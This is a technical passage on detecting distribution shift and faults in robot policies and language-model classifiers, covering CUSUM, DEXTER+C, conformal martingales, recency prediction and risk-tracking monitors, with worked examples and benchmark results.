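Three standard monitors gave no useful warning. One, which measures how well a few combined features can reconstruct the inputs, never raised an alarm. Another, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the distribution of one feature at a time and detected no change in the three features that mattered most to the classifier. It gave one low p-value, 0.004, for the share of people who sought treatment, but the p-value was no longer low at the next step.

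The third monitor raised an alarm whenever the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions, passed a limit for any of the 22 features. It raised one at 14 of the 21 points tested. Lafrance and colleagues describe these alarms as sporadic sampling noise. They were frequent, but they must have been false alarms about the inputs, because the simulation didn't change the inputs' distribution. The first came when the link had weakened by only 5 percent, and the divergence didn't grow with the drift. An operator would probably have learned to ignore this monitor before the classifier became unreliable.

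A monitor that used the true outcomes did much better when labels arrived immediately. It first detected a drop in precision of more than five percentage points when the link had weakened by 15 percent, and it raised an alarm at every step from 25 percent on. When labels arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulated period of about five weeks.

A robot policy gets some of its labels quickly. The next state shows whether an action had its expected effect, so a transition model can detect changed dynamics one step later. Other outcomes arrive late or never appear in the robot's data. If a supplier switches to a weaker glue, for example, a robot that assembles boxes may see the same parts, make the same movements and record the same final positions, while more of the boxes come apart in transit. No threshold on the robot's scores would reveal these failures, so someone has to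 inspect the boxes.

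## Adding up evidence over time

A detector with a single-step threshold compares each score with the threshold and then discards it. A hundred slightly high scores in a row trigger no alarm if each is below the threshold, although together they may be strong evidence of a fault. A detector that keeps a running total can use that evidence.

### The CUSUM rule

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM (cumulative sum) in 1954. Mittag and colleagues give its update rule as

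> g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the score at step t, v is its average in normal operation, and k is a small allowance called the slack. The total g starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a chosen level. Suppose v is 10, k is 1 and the alarm level is 4. Each step then adds the score minus 11, and the total can't fall below 0:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
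| Score | 12 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Score minus 11 | +1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The alarm comes at step 5, although no score is above 13. At step 2 the total would be −1, so the rule resets it to 0. Without the reset, a long normal period would build up a large negative total that a later fault would first have to cancel.

The slack determines which shifts build up in the total. If a fault raises the average score by 0.3 and the slack is 0.5, the total loses 0.2 per step on average and keeps returning to zero, so an alarm occurs only after a chance run of high scores. If the fault raises the average by 1, the total gains about 0.5 per step.

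For independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation gives the average number of steps to an alarm:

> (exp(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

where d is the shift minus the slack, and b is the alarm level plus 1.17. (If d is 0, the average is b².) With a shift of 0, the formula gives the average time to a false alarm. The table compares four detectors that each raise a false alarm about once in 10,000 steps:

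| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Single-step threshold of 3.72 | CUSUM, slack 0.25, level 13.1 | CUSUM, slack 0.5, level 7.4 | CUSUM, slack 1, level 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,800 steps | 200 | 520 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 1,560 | 49 | 73 | 270 |
| 1 | 306 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 23 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In each column, the best slack is about half the shift, so developers should base the slack on the smallest shift that matters. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection only slightly. With a slack of 0.5, raising the level from 5 to 7.4 makes false alarms about eleven times rarer, from one in 940 steps to one in 10,000, while a shift of 1 takes only 5 more steps to detect.

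### The slow ramp again

The previous section's example was a drift that raises the mean score by 0.01 standard deviations per step, which a single-step threshold typically detects after 165 steps. If the shape of the drift is known, the detector can add up exactly the right evidence. After i steps the mean has risen by c·i, with c = 0.01. The score s_i then contributes the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the drift than in normal operation:

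> c·i·s_i − (c·i)²/2

If the drift is real, s_i averages c·i, so the expected contribution is (c·i)²/2. Adding up t steps gives approximately

> c²·t³ / 6

The expected evidence reaches an alarm level of ln(10,000), or 9.21, after about 82 steps, when the mean has risen by only 0.8 standard deviations. If the drift is half as fast, this takes about 130 steps.

This calculation assumes that steps are independent, that scores are Gaussian with a constant spread, and that both the start and the slope of the drift are known. If the start is unknown, the detector can keep a separate total for every possible starting step and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the level. The alarm comes no later than it would with a known start, because the correct start is among those tracked. But the guarantee weakens from at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average of at least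 10,000 steps between false alarms, much as with the single-step threshold.

Assuming the wrong slope can hurt detection much more. If the detector assumes half the true slope, the expected evidence takes 90 steps instead of 82 to reach the same level. If it assumes twice the true slope, the expected evidence stays at zero however long the drift lasts, because the scores fit the assumed drift no better than they fit normal operation. Underestimating the slope is therefore safer than overestimating it.

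Plain CUSUM can be used without knowing the shape of the drift. With a slack of 0.25 or 0.5 and the alarm levels in the table, the running total triggers an alarm after roughly 75 to 90 steps of this drift, ignoring noise. Nearly all the gain over the single-step threshold therefore comes from adding up the scores.

### Why CUSUM did badly in the benchmarks

CUSUM came last of the eight detectors in Mittag and colleagues' lunar-lander benchmark, although they had expected it to suit the gradual drift there. It had an average AUROC of 0.495 over the nine faults and an average delay of 145.5 steps. In their later study of ACTI, CUSUM's AUROC for gradual drift was 0.501 on the lander, 0.428 on the two-link pendulum and 0.610 on Breakout.

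One reason is that CUSUM's totals in the later study grew even when nothing was wrong. It summed the deviations of each state reading from its overall normal average, in both directions, and took the largest total as the score. A lander starts high and ends on the ground, so its height is above average for much of a normal flight and below average for the rest, and these deviations add up.

The results for a fault called a correlation break support this explanation. This fault shuffles some readings over time, which preserves their usual averages but not their usual order. Shuffled deviations soon cancel out, while those in a normal run build up, so faulty runs should get lower totals. CUSUM's AUROC was below 0.5 in all five environments where Mittag and colleagues tested this fault, and as low as 0.368 on one of the walking robots.

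In the main comparison of four abrupt faults, CUSUM did much better on the three walking and running robots (0.86 to 0.88) than in the other three environments (0.59 to 0.64). The joints of a running robot swing around a constant average, so normal deviations largely cancel when summed.

A trend in normal scores makes the total unreliable. Suppose a normal score is 0.5 standard deviations below its overall average in the first half of a 500-step flight and 0.5 above it in the second. With a slack of 0.25, the total stays near zero for 250 steps, then climbs by 0.25 per step and ends above 60, even though the flight had no fault. An alarm level of 13 would cause a false alarm on almost every flight. The trend also hides faults. A fault that raises the score by 0.5 in the first half only brings it up to the overall average, so the total stays near zero.

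Correlation between steps causes a similar problem. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as for independent scores. A CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 10,000 steps would then raise at least one every few hundred steps.

CUSUM worked in the same study when its input contained a clear signal. As a check, Mittag and colleagues created a drift that affected only the rewards and ran CUSUM on those rewards. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 for the weakest drift to 0.96 for the strongest.

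A better input for a robot would probably be a transition model's error minus its usual value at the same time step, so v(t) would replace the average v in the update rule. Neither benchmark tested this combination. Developers can set the alarm level from episode maxima, as for any other score.

### DEXTER+C

DEXTER+C applies a running total to the scores of DEXTER, the detector based on features of the last ten states. Nasvytis and colleagues describe it in four steps:

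1. Compute DEXTER's average score on half of the held-out normal data.
2. For each episode in the other half, add up the deviations from this average and note the highest total.
3. Set the alarm level so that only 1 percent of these highest totals exceed it.
4. In use, update the total with the CUSUM rule, but without any slack.

They gave PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model, a running total of the same kind and called it PEDM+C. The table shows the average number of steps to an alarm. Runs without an alarm count as the maximum episode length, about 200 steps:

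| Shift | PEDM+C | DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent noise with no task | 200 | 20 to 28 |
| Persistent noise in CartPole's readings | 79 to 199 | 13 to 23 |
| Persistent noise in the two-link pendulum's readings | 80 to 199 | 8 to 43 |
| Minor faults in CartPole | 76 to 200 | 42 to 48 |
| Severe faults in CartPole | 1 to 3 | 50 to 200 |
| Minor faults in Reacher | 199 to 201 | 44 to 54 |
| Severe faults in Reacher | 53 to 201 | 52 to 130 |

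DEXTER+C was usually much faster than PEDM+C, except on severe faults in CartPole, which PEDM+C caught almost at once. In Reacher, PEDM's scores separated four of the five severe faults from normal behavior almost perfectly, yet PEDM+C took more than 190 steps to detect three of those four. An alarm based on a running total can still fail to go off if its threshold is too high.

DEXTER+C's detection delays are suspiciously uniform. It took between 42 and 54 steps to detect each of the ten minor faults, whatever their kind, and was rarely faster for the severe versions. This may be because the published algorithm lets the running total fall below zero when calibrating the alarm level, but not in use. Suppose DEXTER's normal scores are 1 below average for the first 100 steps and 1 above average for the next 100. During calibration, the total falls to −100 and climbs back to 0, so its highest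 value is 0. In use, the total stays at 0 for 100 steps and then climbs to 100, so every normal episode would cause a false alarm at about the same step.

Without such a trend, and with independent scores, the mismatch would only raise the false-alarm rate per episode from 1 to about 2 percent. Because the total has no slack, it also wanders further the longer an episode lasts, so a level set on 200-step episodes would cause false alarms in about 14 percent of 400-step ones.

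These tests also don't isolate the benefit of adding up the scores, because they report no delay for DEXTER alone. The ACTI study tested both versions against clean twins:

| Shift | DEXTER, AUROC | DEXTER+C, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift, lander | 0.679 | 0.657 |
| Gradual drift, pendulum | 0.707 | 0.655 |
| Gradual drift, Breakout | 0.801 | 0.744 |
| Delayed observations, lander | 0.508 | 0.570 |
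| Delayed observations, Breakout | 0.639 | 0.720 |
| Four abrupt faults, average of six environments | 0.905 | 0.900 |

The running total helped with delayed observations, which start at full strength and stay there. It made the ranking worse for gradual drift, where it might have been expected to help most. This may be because the total still contains chance deviations from before the drift began, which can be larger than the drift's early effect. For the abrupt faults, the average detection delay was 131.8 steps with the running total and 46.4 without it. The alarm levels probably explain much of this difference, since only DEXTER+C's level limited false alarms per episode.

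### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test limits false alarms only if the result is checked once. A monitor checks it after every step, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. One solution is to treat the evidence like money in a fair game.

Start with a capital of 1 and bet on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. A process of this kind is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. If the capital can't become negative, then in normal operation

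> P(the capital ever reaches C) ≤ 1/C

A gambler who starts a fair game with a capital of 1 has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching C and have more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

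Conformal martingales apply this idea to ranks. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) measures how far each observation is from its nearest neighbour among all those so far. The value p_t is the share of observations whose distance is smaller than the newest one's, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, these values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

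A simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if p_t is above one half and by 0.5 otherwise. In normal operation the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. If a shift puts 80 percent of the values above one half, the natural logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.19 per observation on average, and the capital reaches 100 after about 25 observations.

The changes such a test detects depend on its input. In a demonstration with a simulated robot, the colour of the table changed slightly during data collection. The capital jumped after the change, both for raw images and for the internal features of an ordinarily trained policy. Majumdar then trained a policy to keep the capital low, so that its features no longer showed the colour. As a result, the policy worked with very different colours, and the detector no longer found a shift in its features. A test on such features could be useful as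 a failure alarm, but as a novelty alarm it would miss the colour change.

Successive steps of one episode are rarely exchangeable. The capital might therefore grow even on a normal flight, because the lander's position changes smoothly. The method is safer with one observation per episode.

### Predicting which episode is newer

The recency-prediction method of Luo and colleagues follows this advice. A classifier tries to tell new episodes from old ones, and if nothing has changed, it can only guess. The procedure is as follows:

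1. Divide the original episodes into an older set, a more recent set and a held-back set.
2. Train a neural network on pairs of one older and one more recent episode, in random order, to pick the more recent one.
3. After each new episode, pair it with a held-back one and let the network pick the newer of the two.
4. Update the capital, add the new episode to the recent set and continue training.

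After n new episodes with S_n correct answers, the capital is

> M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n

A correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. If the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 new episodes, even if every answer is correct, and about 26 at 80 percent accuracy.

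The logarithm of the capital, S_n − 0.62·n, is a running total much like CUSUM's. The 0.62 subtracted per episode is the normal average of 0.5 correct answers plus a slack of 0.12, so a network that is right less than 62 percent of the time builds up no evidence.

The total never resets, however, so the method is slower to raise an alarm after a long normal period. After 100 normal episodes, the logarithm of the capital is about −12 on average. At 80 percent accuracy, an alarm would then take about 92 more episodes instead of 26. Adding CUSUM's reset would remove this extra delay, but the guarantee would then limit how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

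Luo and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing by camera in a flight simulator and on the floating robot from the previous section, whose docking target was gradually covered. The method detected gradual changes up to eleven times as fast as an earlier method. In all their experiments, it raised the alarm before the system failed.

The guarantee requires exchangeable episodes and, strictly, a fresh held-back episode for every comparison. If the same few held-back episodes are reused, a chance peculiarity they share could repeatedly help the network, and the capital would grow even without a shift. Luo and colleagues intend the method for decisions between episodes, such as when to retrain a policy, not for stopping a robot during an episode. Detection takes less time with a fleet because each robot's run counts as an episode.

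### Tracking failures instead of inputs

A running total can also be made up of outcomes, such as a model's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, compare a model's error rate after deployment with its error rate on ordinary data. They compute an upper limit for the ordinary rate and a lower limit for the deployed rate, and the lower limit is valid at every step. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. This bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and shifts that don't raise the error rate by more than the tolerance are treated as harmless.

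A simplified version shows how long this takes. Suppose a robot may fail in at most 10 percent of episodes. The monitor multiplies its capital by 3 after each failure and by 7/9 after each success. The average factor is 1 at a failure rate of 10 percent and below 1 at lower rates, so a monitor that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100 again has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false one. The alarm takes about 30 episodes, or about nine failures, if the failure rate rises to 30 percent, and about 250 episodes, or about 50 failures, if it rises only to 20 percent.

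Someone also has to check whether each episode failed. If people inspect only one episode in ten, chosen at random, the alarm takes ten times as long to go off. The detector by Amoukou and colleagues replaces the missing labels with estimated errors, but its guarantee depends on how those estimates behave after the shift.

### Alarm levels set by simulation

Developers can also set the alarm level by trial, without a formula. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues did this in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as topics for customers' messages. They simulated 200 streams of normal decisions and set each monitor's alarm level so that at most 5 percent of the streams triggered an alarm.

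The test streams contained 200 normal items followed by 200 from changed conditions. In one kind of shift the subject matter was new, and in another many requests fitted none of the listed topics. A third changed only how often each answer was correct, and a fourth changed the list of options, for example by rewording them. Four of the monitors in the table apply CUSUM to different signals. The fifth counts how often the model chose each answer in the last 50 items and compares the counts with the usual frequencies. The table shows the share of streams detected, with the average delay in items in brackets, for the smaller of two models:

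| Monitor | New subject | Requests outside the list | Changed answer frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM of the highest probability | 98% (6) | 98% (11) | 0% | 34% (81) | 2% |
| CUSUM of the entropy | 33% (19) | 0% | 0% | 9% (88) | 4% |
| CUSUM of the distance from normal inputs | 97% (12) | 98% (7) | 0% | 1% (90) | 6% |
| CUSUM of a learned error risk | 99% (6) | 100% (7) | 0% | 36% (57) | 7% |
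| Counts of chosen answers | 97% (10) | 94% (10) | 95% (37) | 70% (96) | 6% |

The choice of signal again matters more than adding up the evidence. The same rule detects nearly every new subject with one signal and only a third of them with another. No CUSUM detected the change in answer frequencies, because each input still looked normal and the model was as confident as before. This shift did not make the smaller model less accurate, so missing it would matter for a novelty alarm but not for a failure alarm.

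Several monitors raised false alarms in more than 5 percent of new normal streams, and Saeed and colleagues call their calibration somewhat optimistic. But the false alarm rate averaged 5.2 percent across all monitors and both models, so the method worked about as intended. These streams consisted of separate messages. A robot's steps are correlated, so developers would have to use whole recorded episodes to preserve that correlation.

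Saeed and colleagues also tested a response to the alarm, in which the model answers only if its estimated error risk is below a stricter limit. On exam questions, the share of streams in which more than 10 percent of the given answers were wrong fell from 98 to 44 percent for the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 percent for the larger one. For requests outside the list, the smaller model's share rose from 20 to 38 percent, so the stricter limit did not make the remaining answers safer there, even when the alarm was correct.

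Counting decisions could also help with the worn lander engine from the previous section. When the engine is at 80 percent power, the policy fires it on 75 percent of steps instead of 60 percent, while the descent looks normal. If steps were independent, the accumulated evidence from the firings alone would reach ln(10,000) after about 185 steps.

### Fixed and moving references

Whether a total keeps growing depends on what the detector compares new data with:

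| Detector | Reference | After a shift has levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a fixed average | Original normal runs | The total keeps climbing if the shift exceeds the slack |
| CUSUM with a moving average | The last few steps | The total falls back to zero |
| Conformal martingale over all data | All observations so far | Growth slows as shifted data become common |
| Recency prediction | Held-back original episodes | The capital keeps growing if the network can tell new from old |

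Adding up evidence doesn't fix the problem of a reference that moves with the scores. In the previous section's example, the average of the last 50 scores lagged only about 0.26 standard deviations behind the drift, so a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 wouldn't accumulate any evidence. A slack below 0.26 would let the total grow, but only while the drift continues.

A fixed reference is therefore usually better for detecting wear and other slow faults, but after a harmless change its total keeps growing until someone resets it.

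### Combining a fast and a slow detector

Nasvytis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining DEXTER with PEDM, because PEDM did better on severe faults and DEXTER on minor ones. Saeed and colleagues recommend using both a CUSUM of the distance from normal inputs and counts of chosen answers, because at least one of the two monitors responded to each of the four kinds of shift.

Using two detectors also produces more false alarms than using one. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, raising an alarm whenever either monitor did could give a false-alarm rate of up to 12 percent with the smaller model and 15 percent with the larger one. Developers can avoid this increase by giving each detector half of the permitted false alarms. In the Gaussian example, this raises the single-step threshold from 3.72 to 3.89 and the alarm level of a CUSUM with a slack of 0.25 from 13.1 to 14.5. The CUSUM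 then takes about 20 steps instead of 18 to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

A single-step threshold adds little to a CUSUM that uses the same score. Even for a shift of 5 standard deviations, the threshold takes about 1 step to detect it and the CUSUM about 3. The threshold's speed matters only if harm follows almost immediately, or if the fault is too brief for the CUSUM's total to build up. Using both detectors is more useful when their scores respond to different faults.

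A reasonable starting point for a robot policy is to use a single-step threshold on a transition model's error for sudden, severe faults and a CUSUM with a fixed reference for each time step for small, persistent ones. If the robot repeats similar episodes, recency prediction can be added to look for wear from one episode to the next. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, because none of these studies compared such a pair with the better of its two detectors alone, on a robot policy and at the same overall false-alarm rate.
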